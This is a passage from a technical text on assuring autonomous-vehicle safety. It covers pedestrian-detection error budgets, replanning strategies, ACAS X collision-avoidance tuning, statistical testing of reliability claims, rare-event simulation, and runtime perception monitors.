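So the car has 24 frames to confirm the pedestrian instead of 30. This corresponds to d = 7 in the formal stability requirement, and a majority vote can tolerate 11 errors instead of 14.

The budget also constrains the confirmation rule. With 30 frames and a 90% detection rate, requiring three detections in a row was well within the limit of one failure to stop per million approaches. With 24 frames, the rule fails about 0.96 times per million, and with 23, about 1.8 times. It therefore meets the limit only if sensing, planning and actuation together take no more than 0.6 seconds and errors are independent.

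Suppose the planner runs on every fifth frame instead of responding at once. A confirmed detection may wait four frames for the next run, which leaves only 20 frames for confirmation. The car then fails to stop about once in 90,000 approaches, 11 times the limit. Requiring only two detections would make it fast enough again, but it would brake unnecessarily on 1.1% of empty approaches, just over the 1% limit.

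The car can also slow down. If t is the total time for everything except confirmation, a car travelling at v metres per second has its 24 frames as long as

v²/15 + (2.4 + t)v ≤ 60

The first term is the stopping distance, and 60 m is the detection range. The extra 0.4 seconds of waiting raises t to 1.0, so the car has to approach at just under 50 km/h instead of 54.

A slow planner also uses up the budget. If a vision-language model like the one in DriveMind took a full second to answer, the car would have 16 frames left for confirmation and would fail to stop about once in 7,700 approaches. It would have to slow to about 46 km/h to meet the limit. A layered design avoids this by leaving emergency braking to a simple, fast rule and using the model for decisions that can wait, such as whether to take a detour.

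### Bold and cautious agents

The world can change while an agent is planning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that such changes will undermine the assumptions it started from. This raises the question of how often an agent should reconsider its plans.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares strategies for replanning in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

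Schut and Wooldridge added an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. It treats deliberation as an action with a value of its own:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the plan − cost of the time it takes

The agent should reconsider only when this is worth more than carrying on. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge approximate the comparison with a simple rule. The agent reconsiders if

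distance to its target > average distance on the grid / estimated number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 steps and the agent expects two new holes, it reconsiders when its target is more than 5 steps away.

The experiments included 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. The settings varied in how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80, and how long planning took, from 0 to 4 time steps. Effectiveness was the share of the achievable score that the agent collected. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective than the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28, and less effective above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent did worst because it replanned after every move. The adaptive agent was then about as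 effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

Schut and Wooldridge also measured commitment. If an agent carries out k of a plan's n actions before replanning, its commitment is

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

which is 0 for the cautious agent and 1 for the bold one. The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world changed faster. It also fell as planning became slower, which may seem odd, since slow planning makes each new plan more expensive. Their explanation is that more can happen while the agent is planning, so it pays to replan sooner.

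These results are more useful for routine decisions, such as which lane to take, than for the crossing. A main danger of constant replanning in a car is that it will respond to false reports. The agents in these experiments see the whole grid correctly and never face this danger, so the results probably understate the benefit of commitment. But an agent that misses a hole loses only 10 points and carries on, so its average score is a poor guide to situations where a single late decision can kill someone. The adaptive agent also knows in advance how often holes appear, and that rate never changes during a trial.

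### Measuring plan stability

The commitment score shows how much of a plan the agent carried out, but not whether it was right to stop. An assessor needs several measures. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the crossing throughout, and the car plans to drive on in frames 1 to 8, brake in frames 9 to 11, drive on in frames 12 to 14, and brake from frame 15:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
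| Changes | Frames in which the plan differs from the one before | 3 |
| Reversals | Changes back to a plan that the car has recently dropped | 2 |
| Unneeded changes | Changes beyond those that a planner with a full view of the ground truth would have made | 2 |
| Margin | Frames between the final switch to a safe plan and the last frame that would have been in time | 9 |

The margin uses the 24-frame budget. It is slightly pessimistic because the brief braking in frames 9 to 11 slows the car and gives it more time.

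The size of a plan change matters too. One way to measure it is the largest difference between the old and new planned positions over the next two seconds. At 15 m/s, switching from constant speed to full braking changes the planned position by 15 m. Increasing the deceleration from 3.9 to 4.1 m/s² changes it by 0.4 m, which a passenger would hardly notice. If the planner stores the deceleration as part of the plan, a simple count of plan changes treats both the same.

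### ACAS X and the price of a reversal

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on airliners involves the same trade-off between changing plans too often and changing them too late. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines and assumes that the pilots respond after 5 seconds. Then it chooses the direction that gives more separation, and the mildest instruction that provides enough separation. Many other rules determine when it strengthens, weakens or reverses an instruction.

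In July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but that its rules didn't allow the reversal.

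The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a table of penalties. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the developers calculate the table. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. For vertical manoeuvres, a state consists of five things: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the previous instruction. The actions are the possible instructions, including no instruction. A collision has a very large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction each has a small one. The state has to include the previous instruction to show whether a new one is a reversal, as "climb" is after "descend".

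The optimisation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

1. Give every final state its cost, which is very high for a collision and zero otherwise.
2. Go back one time step. For each state s and instruction a, calculate the expected total cost
   Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)
   where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next state is s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is over the next instruction a′.
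3. Repeat until every time step has its costs.

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the model may need as many as 10 million states, but that a desktop computer can fill in the table in about 10 minutes.

In flight, ACAS X updates its belief once a second. The belief is a set of possible states, each with a weight b(s), and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest average cost:

Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

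The belief therefore changes every second, but the instruction changes only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for changing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for a reversal is 1% of the penalty for a collision. If the risk of collision is 0.3% when the pilots keep climbing and 0.1% when they reverse, the expected penalty for reversing is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1% of a collision, compared with 0.3% for climbing, so the system keeps "climb". If the risk of climbing rises to 2%, the system reverses. The reversal penalty serves as the margin δ, expressed as the extra collision risk that the developers will accept to avoid a reversal.

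Some sensible timing follows from the cost function without an explicit rule. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X may wait before giving an instruction. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that waiting to see which aircraft ends up higher is better than choosing a direction early and having to reverse it. In a simplified version where pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond, the calculation leads the system to give no instruction in the last 5 seconds, when the pilot could not respond in time. The real model allows for a range of response times, so a late instruction may still help.

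The table's developers calculate its costs as if the system will always know the exact state, and account for uncertainty about the state only when the system looks up an instruction. The costs therefore include no benefit from waiting for a better measurement. ACAS X waits at equal altitudes because the aircraft may drift apart. A car at a crossing, however, often needs to wait for a better measurement, so its engineers would have to include future measurements in the model.

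### What tuning the costs achieved

Including a cost for reversals doesn't help if the cost is too low. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that the first version in their tuning effort produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite. After nine versions in 15 months, they compared ACAS X with TCAS again:

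| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Collision risk ratio | 1.48% instead of 3.60% (59% lower) |
| Manoeuvre instructions of all kinds | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened instructions | 6% more |

The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. "Near" means within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Two rows show two figures because the paper's text and its summary of results give different values.

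ACAS X strengthens its instructions more often than TCAS because it starts with the mildest instruction it expects to be safe and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and weakens it later. It did this more than 9,200 times in the simulations, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. The ACAS X design accepts more small corrections in return for fewer large ones, and an assessor who counted every change of plan equally would overlook this trade-off.

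Holland and colleagues also judged individual reversals, and considered one justified only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first instruction and made that instruction unsafe. Otherwise, the system should have given a better first instruction. The same test would work at a crossing. The car has a good reason to reverse its plan if the pedestrian turns back and then changes her mind, but if she has stood still the whole time, the reversal is due to a fault in the car's belief or its planner.

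The alert figures probably overstate the advantage of ACAS X, because they come from more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an instruction. They omit encounters in which only ACAS X would have issued one. EUROCONTROL's later *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) included recorded encounters in which either system issued an instruction, and still found about 60% fewer instructions with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

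Its safety results are more modest. In simulations equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, ACAS Xa improved on TCAS's safety by 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their instructions, and by about 47% when one pilot didn't. The American figure of 59% comes from an earlier version and different airspace, so it isn't directly comparable. TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, though EUROCONTROL considers this difference small compared with the overall gain.

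Fewer instructions also meant less warning in some cases. Both systems normally alert pilots to nearby traffic before instructing them to manoeuvre. In encounters with an aircraft that had no such system, ACAS Xa did not give this alert at least 5 seconds before the instruction in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS. It also gave no manoeuvre instruction in 15% of very close encounters, compared with 3% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed no loss of safety from this, because the aircraft in all these encounters were converging very slowly.

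The results depend on how well the model matches real traffic. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 2,783 more instructions than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the model didn't include that procedure. A driving model that left out school buses or police officers would probably lead to similar errors.

Fixed restrictions on changes of plan need particular care. An infinite penalty for a second reversal prevents pilots from getting ten in a row, but it also rules out a second reversal that might be necessary. TCAS and ACAS Xa also withhold manoeuvre instructions close to the ground. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over the Potomac in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* quotes the manager of the US aviation regulator's TCAS programme as saying that neither system would have told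 the jet's pilots to manoeuvre, because of this restriction. In a simulation, a prototype of ACAS X for helicopters would have alerted the army crew to the traffic 73 seconds before the collision.

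## Collecting statistical evidence that the criteria are met

Suppose the error budget for the crossing is 14 misses in 30 frames, and the team building the car claims that its classifier exceeds this budget on at most one occupied approach in 10,000. To test the claim, the team can record approaches, establish the ground truth for each, and count how many contain 15 or more misses. A safety driver can drive the car, so the test doesn't have to endanger anyone, but it requires very many approaches.

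### How many clean encounters a claim needs

If each encounter fails independently with probability p, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the team needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,955.8

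or 29,956 clean encounters. For the stricter limit of one in a million, the earlier fleet of 1,000 cars would need 150 days to collect the 3 million clean approaches required.

With one failure in the record, the bound is the value of p at which one failure or none would be 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

If the system fails in one of the 29,956 encounters, the record supports only a failure rate of one in 6,300. Supporting the original claim would then require 47,437 encounters with one failure, or about 63,000 with two.

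The team should decide how many failures it will allow before it starts testing. If it plans for 29,956 encounters without a failure and extends the test to 47,437 only after seeing one, a bad classifier gets two chances to pass. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A classifier that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 284,000 encounters.

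### Why frames are not independent trials

Counting the 29,970 frames in 999 approaches, rather than the approaches themselves, would overstate the evidence, because frames from the same approach are so alike that each one adds little evidence. The same is true of the 181,000 images of the Prius.

Let σ² be the variance of the result in one frame (1 for a miss, 0 for a detection), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of the m frames in an encounter. The variance of their sum has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

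[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent frames it would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets, known as the design effect, is how much the correlation inflates it. For 30 frames and a correlation of 0.5,

1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, and 30 / 15.5 ≈ 1.9

An encounter therefore provides about as much evidence as 1.9 independent frames. A faster camera hardly helps, since ten times as many frames per encounter would still provide less evidence than 2 independent frames.

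A correlation of 0.5 between misses in the same encounter is plausible. If the classifier misses 10% of frames overall, this correlation means that when it misses one frame, it has a 55% chance of missing any other given frame from that encounter. In the earlier burst model, with a 5% miss rate and bursts averaging 10 frames, the correlation falls as the gap between frames grows, but it averages 0.41 over all pairs. An encounter then provides as much evidence as about 2.3 independent frames.

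Suppose the team measures a 10% miss rate on 3,000 frames from 100 approaches. The margin of error is 1.1 percentage points if the frames are treated as independent, but 4.2 after correcting for the design effect. This correction applies only to the average miss rate, not to the probability of 15 misses in one approach, so the team still has to count encounters to test its claim.

### When encounters are correlated too

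Twenty approaches to one crossing on the same evening share the same low sun, so their failures may be correlated. If the correlation between any two approaches is 0.1, the design effect for the group is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the team needs roughly 87,000 failure-free encounters instead of 29,956. The team can't estimate this correlation from a record without failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine how much this can matter. Their model is the earlier burst model applied to whole tests, with an overall failure probability x and a probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean tests is

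(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n of them reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 0.9, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, ten times as many as when the tests are independent. If λ = 1, a system with that failure rate has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

Something close to the last case can arise in practice if the test set contains only easy crossings or the checking procedure overlooks failures. An assessor who gives such explanations even a small prior probability, and reasons cautiously, becomes more confident as tests pass without failure, but only up to a point. After that, confidence falls towards zero, because even a good system should eventually have failed. A few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than none, as Salako and Zhao found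 in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Each failure still greatly increases the amount of testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more.

This worst-case analysis gives the team a reason to check the test itself, although few assessors would distrust a system for passing too many tests. The team can slip recordings with known failures into the test to see whether the checking procedure finds them, and compare the test's mix of sites, speeds and light with what the cars meet in service.

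### Measuring plan changes

The stability criterion needs its own data. Suppose a test produces 300 hours of driving and 3,000 approaches to occupied crossings:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Plan changes | 6,000, or 20 per hour |
| Changes reversed within 5 seconds | 900, or 15% |
| Time left before the last safe moment, median | 2.0 s |
| Time left, lowest 1% of approaches | Under 1.1 s |
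| Time left, smallest value | 0.3 s |

The number of changes per hour depends on the route, so it is useful mainly for comparing software versions on the same roads. The share of changes that are later reversed is better evidence of a fault, but a single encounter can produce ten reversals. The team should therefore also report the share of encounters with at least one reversal.

The time left matters most for safety, but its average is almost useless because a few very late changes barely affect it, so the smallest value is more informative. By the same reasoning as for clean encounters, the team can be 95% confident that at most 3/n of approaches leave less time than the smallest of n measured values. Here, that means at most one approach in 1,000 leaves less than 0.3 seconds. This bound holds for any distribution of times, provided the approaches are independent.

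The team has to compile the list of encounters from the ground truth, because a list compiled from the log of plan changes would leave out every approach on which the car should have changed its plan but didn't. Encounters in which the need to change the plan arose too late for any car to stop belong in a separate category.

Safety drivers complicate the count because they sometimes take over before the car has shown what it would do. The team can replay those encounters in simulation, but should not use the number of takeovers as a substitute. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so that takeovers become rarer because drivers miss more dangers.

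### Simulating rare failures

If late changes are rare, ordinary simulation is slow as well. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within 1% takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common in the simulator, then weighting each failed run by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator.

If the car brakes at the first detection and misses occur independently in 10% of frames, it fails to stop with probability 10⁻³⁰, which is too rare to observe in ordinary simulation. If the simulator raises the miss rate to 90%, the car fails in 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, of runs. Weighting each failure by (0.1/0.9)³⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻²⁹, recovers the original probability of 10⁻³⁰. A thousand runs are enough for a fair estimate.

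Deciding where to add missed detections is the hard part for a real system. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy trained a small neural network to set the detection rate based on the distance to the car ahead. They ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round, they selected the most dangerous runs and adjusted the rates to make similar runs more likely, giving more weight to those that were more probable in reality. They then computed the estimate from a final 100 runs.

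In the scenario, one car is following another at 70 km/h, starting 15 m behind, when the car in front brakes suddenly. A gap of less than 2 m counts as a crash.

| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| 50% detection rate throughout | 77 in 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% detection rate throughout | 748 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
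| Adaptive | 52 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The 50% rate causes the most crashes but gives by far the worst estimates. It adds misses even where they make no difference, so its crashes are extremely improbable in reality, and it hardly ever samples the more probable ones. The adaptive method keeps detection near its normal rate while the cars are far apart and lowers it only at distances where a miss is dangerous.

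Nobody can check the adaptive estimate against the true value, because finding that value would take too many runs. The estimate's standard error is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly as large as the estimate itself. Repeating the procedure with two other ways of ranking the runs gave estimates of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the order of magnitude seems sound for this simulator.

How well the estimated crash probability applies to a real car depends entirely on the perception error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted theirs to 37,498 labelled obstacles, using each one's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model assigns the higher detection probability to the found one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model leaves out weather, time of day and false alarms. It also draws each frame's result independently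 once the obstacle's features are fixed. If one vehicle in a million were invisible to the detector in every frame, the real crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate.

The scenario can also be too narrow. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a lecture on the method, Ramamoorthy (2026) asks whether it is "big enough" and contrasts the 2 m rule with right-of-way rules at junctions.

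The experiment tested crashes, but an engineer could adapt it to late changes of plan by ranking runs according to the time left before the last safe moment. The error model should then take the previous frame's result as an input to reproduce bursts of errors. Road data can provide a partial check on the simulator. If the simulator predicts that 1% of approaches leave less than 0.5 seconds before that moment, 3,000 recorded approaches should contain about 30 of them. If they contain 90, the team has no reason to trust the simulator's figure for much rarer events.

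### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The sample size calculations so far don't use anything the team knew before the test. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which prior they choose.

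Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states a goal ε, stricter than the required bound p, and a confidence θ that the system already meets it. Zhao and colleagues then find the prior that fits these statements and gives the lowest confidence in p after the test. For a clean record, this prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, so the confidence is

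θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the crossing, let p be one in 10,000 and ε one in 100,000. The number of clean encounters needed for 95% confidence is:

| Prior confidence that the classifier meets the goal | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues give an example for fatal accidents that uses the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the upper bound. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the rate is 100 times lower than the bound, and 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

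A single fatality can undermine strong prior confidence. For a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 186 million fatality-free miles. One fatality raises this to 3.9 billion miles, 21 times as many, but raises the ordinary requirement by a factor of only 1.6. In the worst case consistent with the prior, a system that meets the goal almost never fails, so a failure is strong evidence that the system doesn't meet the goal. No amount of fatality-free driving can justify a bound stricter than ε.

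The weak point is θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults, but few such records exist for driverless cars. The team also mustn't use the same simulations both to justify θ and as test results.

Frequent events, such as reversals, need less caution. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, estimate the rate of an event after t hours of observation as

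(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

where n is the number of events seen, λ₀ is the rate the engineers expected, and t₀ is the number of hours of data they consider that expectation worth. If they can't agree on single values, they can use ranges. Suppose they expected 1 to 2 reversals an hour and valued this at 50 to 100 hours of data. After 900 reversals in 300 hours, the estimate is between 2.5 and 2.9 an hour.

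The observed rate of 3 lies outside this range because the expectation was too low and still influences the estimates. The range reflects disagreement about the prior and isn't a confidence interval, so the team should report the raw rate next to it. For events that have never occurred, such as a robot wrecking the structure it is cleaning, the 2024 method also calculates upper and lower estimates from partial priors.

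### After an update or a change of conditions

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but teams often update software during testing. After an update, earlier results count as evidence only to the extent that the team has reason to believe the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper puts numbers on this. Suppose the old version has just reached 95% confidence, starting from 90% prior confidence in the goal. The new version then needs the following additional clean evidence. The middle column is their fatality example, and the last applies their formula to the crossing:

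| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles | Extra approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,400 |
| 80% | 170 million | 21,900 |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as much evidence as the old one did, because the team's strong prior confidence was in the old version and carries over only through the claim that the new one is no worse. If the team can directly justify the same 90% confidence in the new version, it is better to start again with 8,300 approaches.

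A record of steady improvement doesn't establish that the latest version of a system meets the criteria. Zhao and colleagues stress that reliability can rise on average while an individual update lowers it, and the next prediction is always about the system after its latest update. For example, after Waymo's August 2025 release, earlier versions' incident-free encounters with stopped school buses were no longer good evidence of how its cars would behave near one.

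The team can limit the loss by keeping evidence about each component separate. If an update changes only the planner, the statistics on bursts of misses remain largely valid, although a planner that brakes harder may tilt the camera and alter them. The team can also run a new classifier on old recordings, but these are less useful for testing a new planner because the pedestrians in them react to what the old car did.

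Moving the car to another city has a similar effect, even if the software stays the same. In the earlier low-sun example, the car failed to stop on about one approach in 500. If one approach in five is into low sun in the new city, instead of one in 20, the failure rate rises to one in 118. The team can calculate this in advance by weighting each condition's failure rate by its new share, but only for conditions it has tested. For a rate that drifts during operation, Zhao and colleagues suggest using change-point detection to find when it shifted and then recalibrating the estimate.

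### What a guarantee for a learned component covers

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a realistic aim for a learned component is a statistical guarantee of the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the upper limit on the component's error rate, and δ is the accepted chance that an unrepresentative sample has made the component look better than it is. The 95% bound on the crossing claim has this form, with ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 5%. Bensalem and colleagues concede that such a bound is weaker than a proof that no failures occur, but they consider such a proof infeasible in an unpredictable environment.

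The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the operational distribution, meaning the mix of situations the component encounters in use. It does not cover any particular image or images chosen by an attacker. Extending such guarantees from the component to the whole system is still a research problem. Bensalem and colleagues note that a single error rate for perception is enough only if perception failures are unrelated to failures in other components.

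In the crossing example, a guarantee about individual frames yields a weaker guarantee about the majority vote. Suppose the team has established that the classifier misses at most 5% of frames, but assumes nothing about how the misses cluster. Approaches then contain at most 1.5 misses on average, so at most 10% of them can contain 15 or more. The team can therefore guarantee only that the majority vote fails in no more than one approach in ten.

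## Monitoring the criteria during operation

Once the car is in service, it has no correct labels to compare with its classifier's reports, so it can't measure its own misclassification rate. If the classifier reports an empty crossing for 30 frames, the car's log looks the same whether the crossing is empty or the classifier has missed a pedestrian 30 times. A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds, therefore has to check something the car can observe.

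### What the car can count exactly

To check the limit on plan changes, the monitor stores a 1 (changed) or a 0 (unchanged) for each of the last w steps and keeps a running total. It can count changes of belief in the same way. Both counts can be computed without the ground truth, but they don't show whether a change was necessary.

The deadline for changing plans is harder to check, because it depends on when the need arose. The car can often reconstruct this afterwards. If it confirms a pedestrian standing at the kerb from 30 m away, she was probably also there when the car was 60 m away. The monitor can then count the earlier empty frames in the log as misses and work out how much time was left when the plan changed. An operator can collect these figures from every car without paying anyone to label images. However, the figures will overstate the car's performance, because they leave out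 pedestrians it never detects.

### Consistency over time

Pedestrians don't vanish from an open street or jump from one side to the other, so reports that imply this are probably wrong. The logic of Hekmatnejad and colleagues can express such checks, but their software examines recordings after the drive. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, describe a monitor that evaluates formulas in a closely related logic as the frames arrive. It keeps only as many frames in memory as the formula needs. They connected it to an object detector and a tracker in the CARLA simulator and gave it two checks:

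- If the detector reports an object well inside the picture with more than 80% confidence, the object must also appear in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence.
- An object's bounding box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%.

Each check took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects in view and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. A frame at the crossing lasts 100 milliseconds, so the checks are fast enough to run on every frame, although formulas that compare many objects at once take much longer. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only speed, so their results don't show how many errors the checks would catch.

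The first check can flag a correct detection as an error. A child who runs out from behind a parked car appears suddenly in the middle of the picture, just as a false detection would. The monitor will report an inconsistency, and a car that responded by ignoring the new object would hit the child. A pedestrian whom the classifier misses in all 30 frames causes no inconsistency, so the monitor will not report the error.

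Formulas that refer to future frames also delay the result. If a formula requires an object classified as a cyclist to keep that class for the next five frames, the monitor finishes evaluating each frame half a second late, after the car has travelled another 7.5 m. Rewriting the formula as a condition on the previous five frames lets the monitor report a change of class as soon as it happens.

Some conditions are hard to state in terms of objects and classes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image, so the monitor doesn't need a separate classifier. Its results agreed closely with the ground truth in robot manipulation tasks. However, the embeddings come from a learned model, which may itself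 miss relevant features.

### Unfamiliar inputs and confidence

A monitor can also compare each image with the training images and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. This catches errors only if the classifier tends to be wrong on unfamiliar images and right on familiar ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, tried two simple monitors of this kind on small photographs, some with altered brightness. One used the classifier's own internal features, and the other used features from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The published figures imply these alarm rates:

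| Features | Alarms on misclassified images | Alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own | 23% | 23% |
| Separate network | 57% | 45% |

The monitor that used the classifier's own features did no better than rejecting images at random. Guerin and colleagues built both monitors to illustrate their evaluation method, and better ones exist. Still, the result shows why a team should measure the link between unfamiliarity and error before relying on it.

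Confidence scores provide another indirect estimate. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the reports it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected number of errors is then the sum of (1 − confidence) over all reports, so 1,000 reports with an average confidence of 95% contain about 50 errors. But a detector usually gives no score for an object it fails to report, so the estimate covers false alarms and wrong classes much better than misses. Calibration can also fail in conditions that the calibration data didn't include, such as fog.

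### Comparing sensors with a diagnostic graph

If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, but a single test comparing them can't show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many tests in a diagnostic graph. The graph lists the ways each component or its output can fail, such as "the camera missed an obstacle", and connects each test to the failures that could affect its result. The monitor runs all the tests and looks for the failures that best explain the results.

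A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the exact set of failures, provided there are no more than κ of them. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar all cover the crossing, and the monitor compares each pair:

| What happened | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the pedestrian | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| The lidar and the radar both miss her | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
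| All three miss her | Agree | Agree | Agree |

This graph is 1-diagnosable because each single failure produces a unique pattern, but it isn't 2-diagnosable because the top two rows are identical. A monitor that selects the smallest explanation will identify the camera as faulty in both rows, including the one where only the camera is right. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) traces the idea to research on computers whose processors test one another. The same difficulty arises there because several faulty processors can give matching wrong answers.

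Antonante and colleagues applied their method to the obstacle detection in Apollo, the open-source driving software, with 16 possible failures and 18 tests. How many simultaneous failures the monitor can identify depends on how good the tests are:

| Behaviour of the tests | Failures identified with certainty |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it checks has failed | Up to 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it checks has failed | Up to 3 |
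| A test may pass whenever something it checks has failed | None |

The tests in the bottom row are the easiest to build. For unreliable tests, Antonante and colleagues also used a probabilistic version, which learns each test's error rates and then calculates the most likely set of failures.

In simulated drives with pedestrians, cyclists, an overturned lorry and other hazards, the probabilistic version classified 93.3% of the possible failures correctly. Comparing consecutive moments as well raised this to 93.6%. A simple rule that always attributes a failure to the less reliable sensor got 92.4% right. As with the confusion matrix, these figures are high partly because most failures are absent most of the time. The monitor detected only 67% of the failures that occurred, and 15% of those it reported were false. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed correctly indicated whether anything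 had failed 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic version. The alarm rule is therefore better for deciding when to be careful, although the graph is more useful for finding out what to repair.

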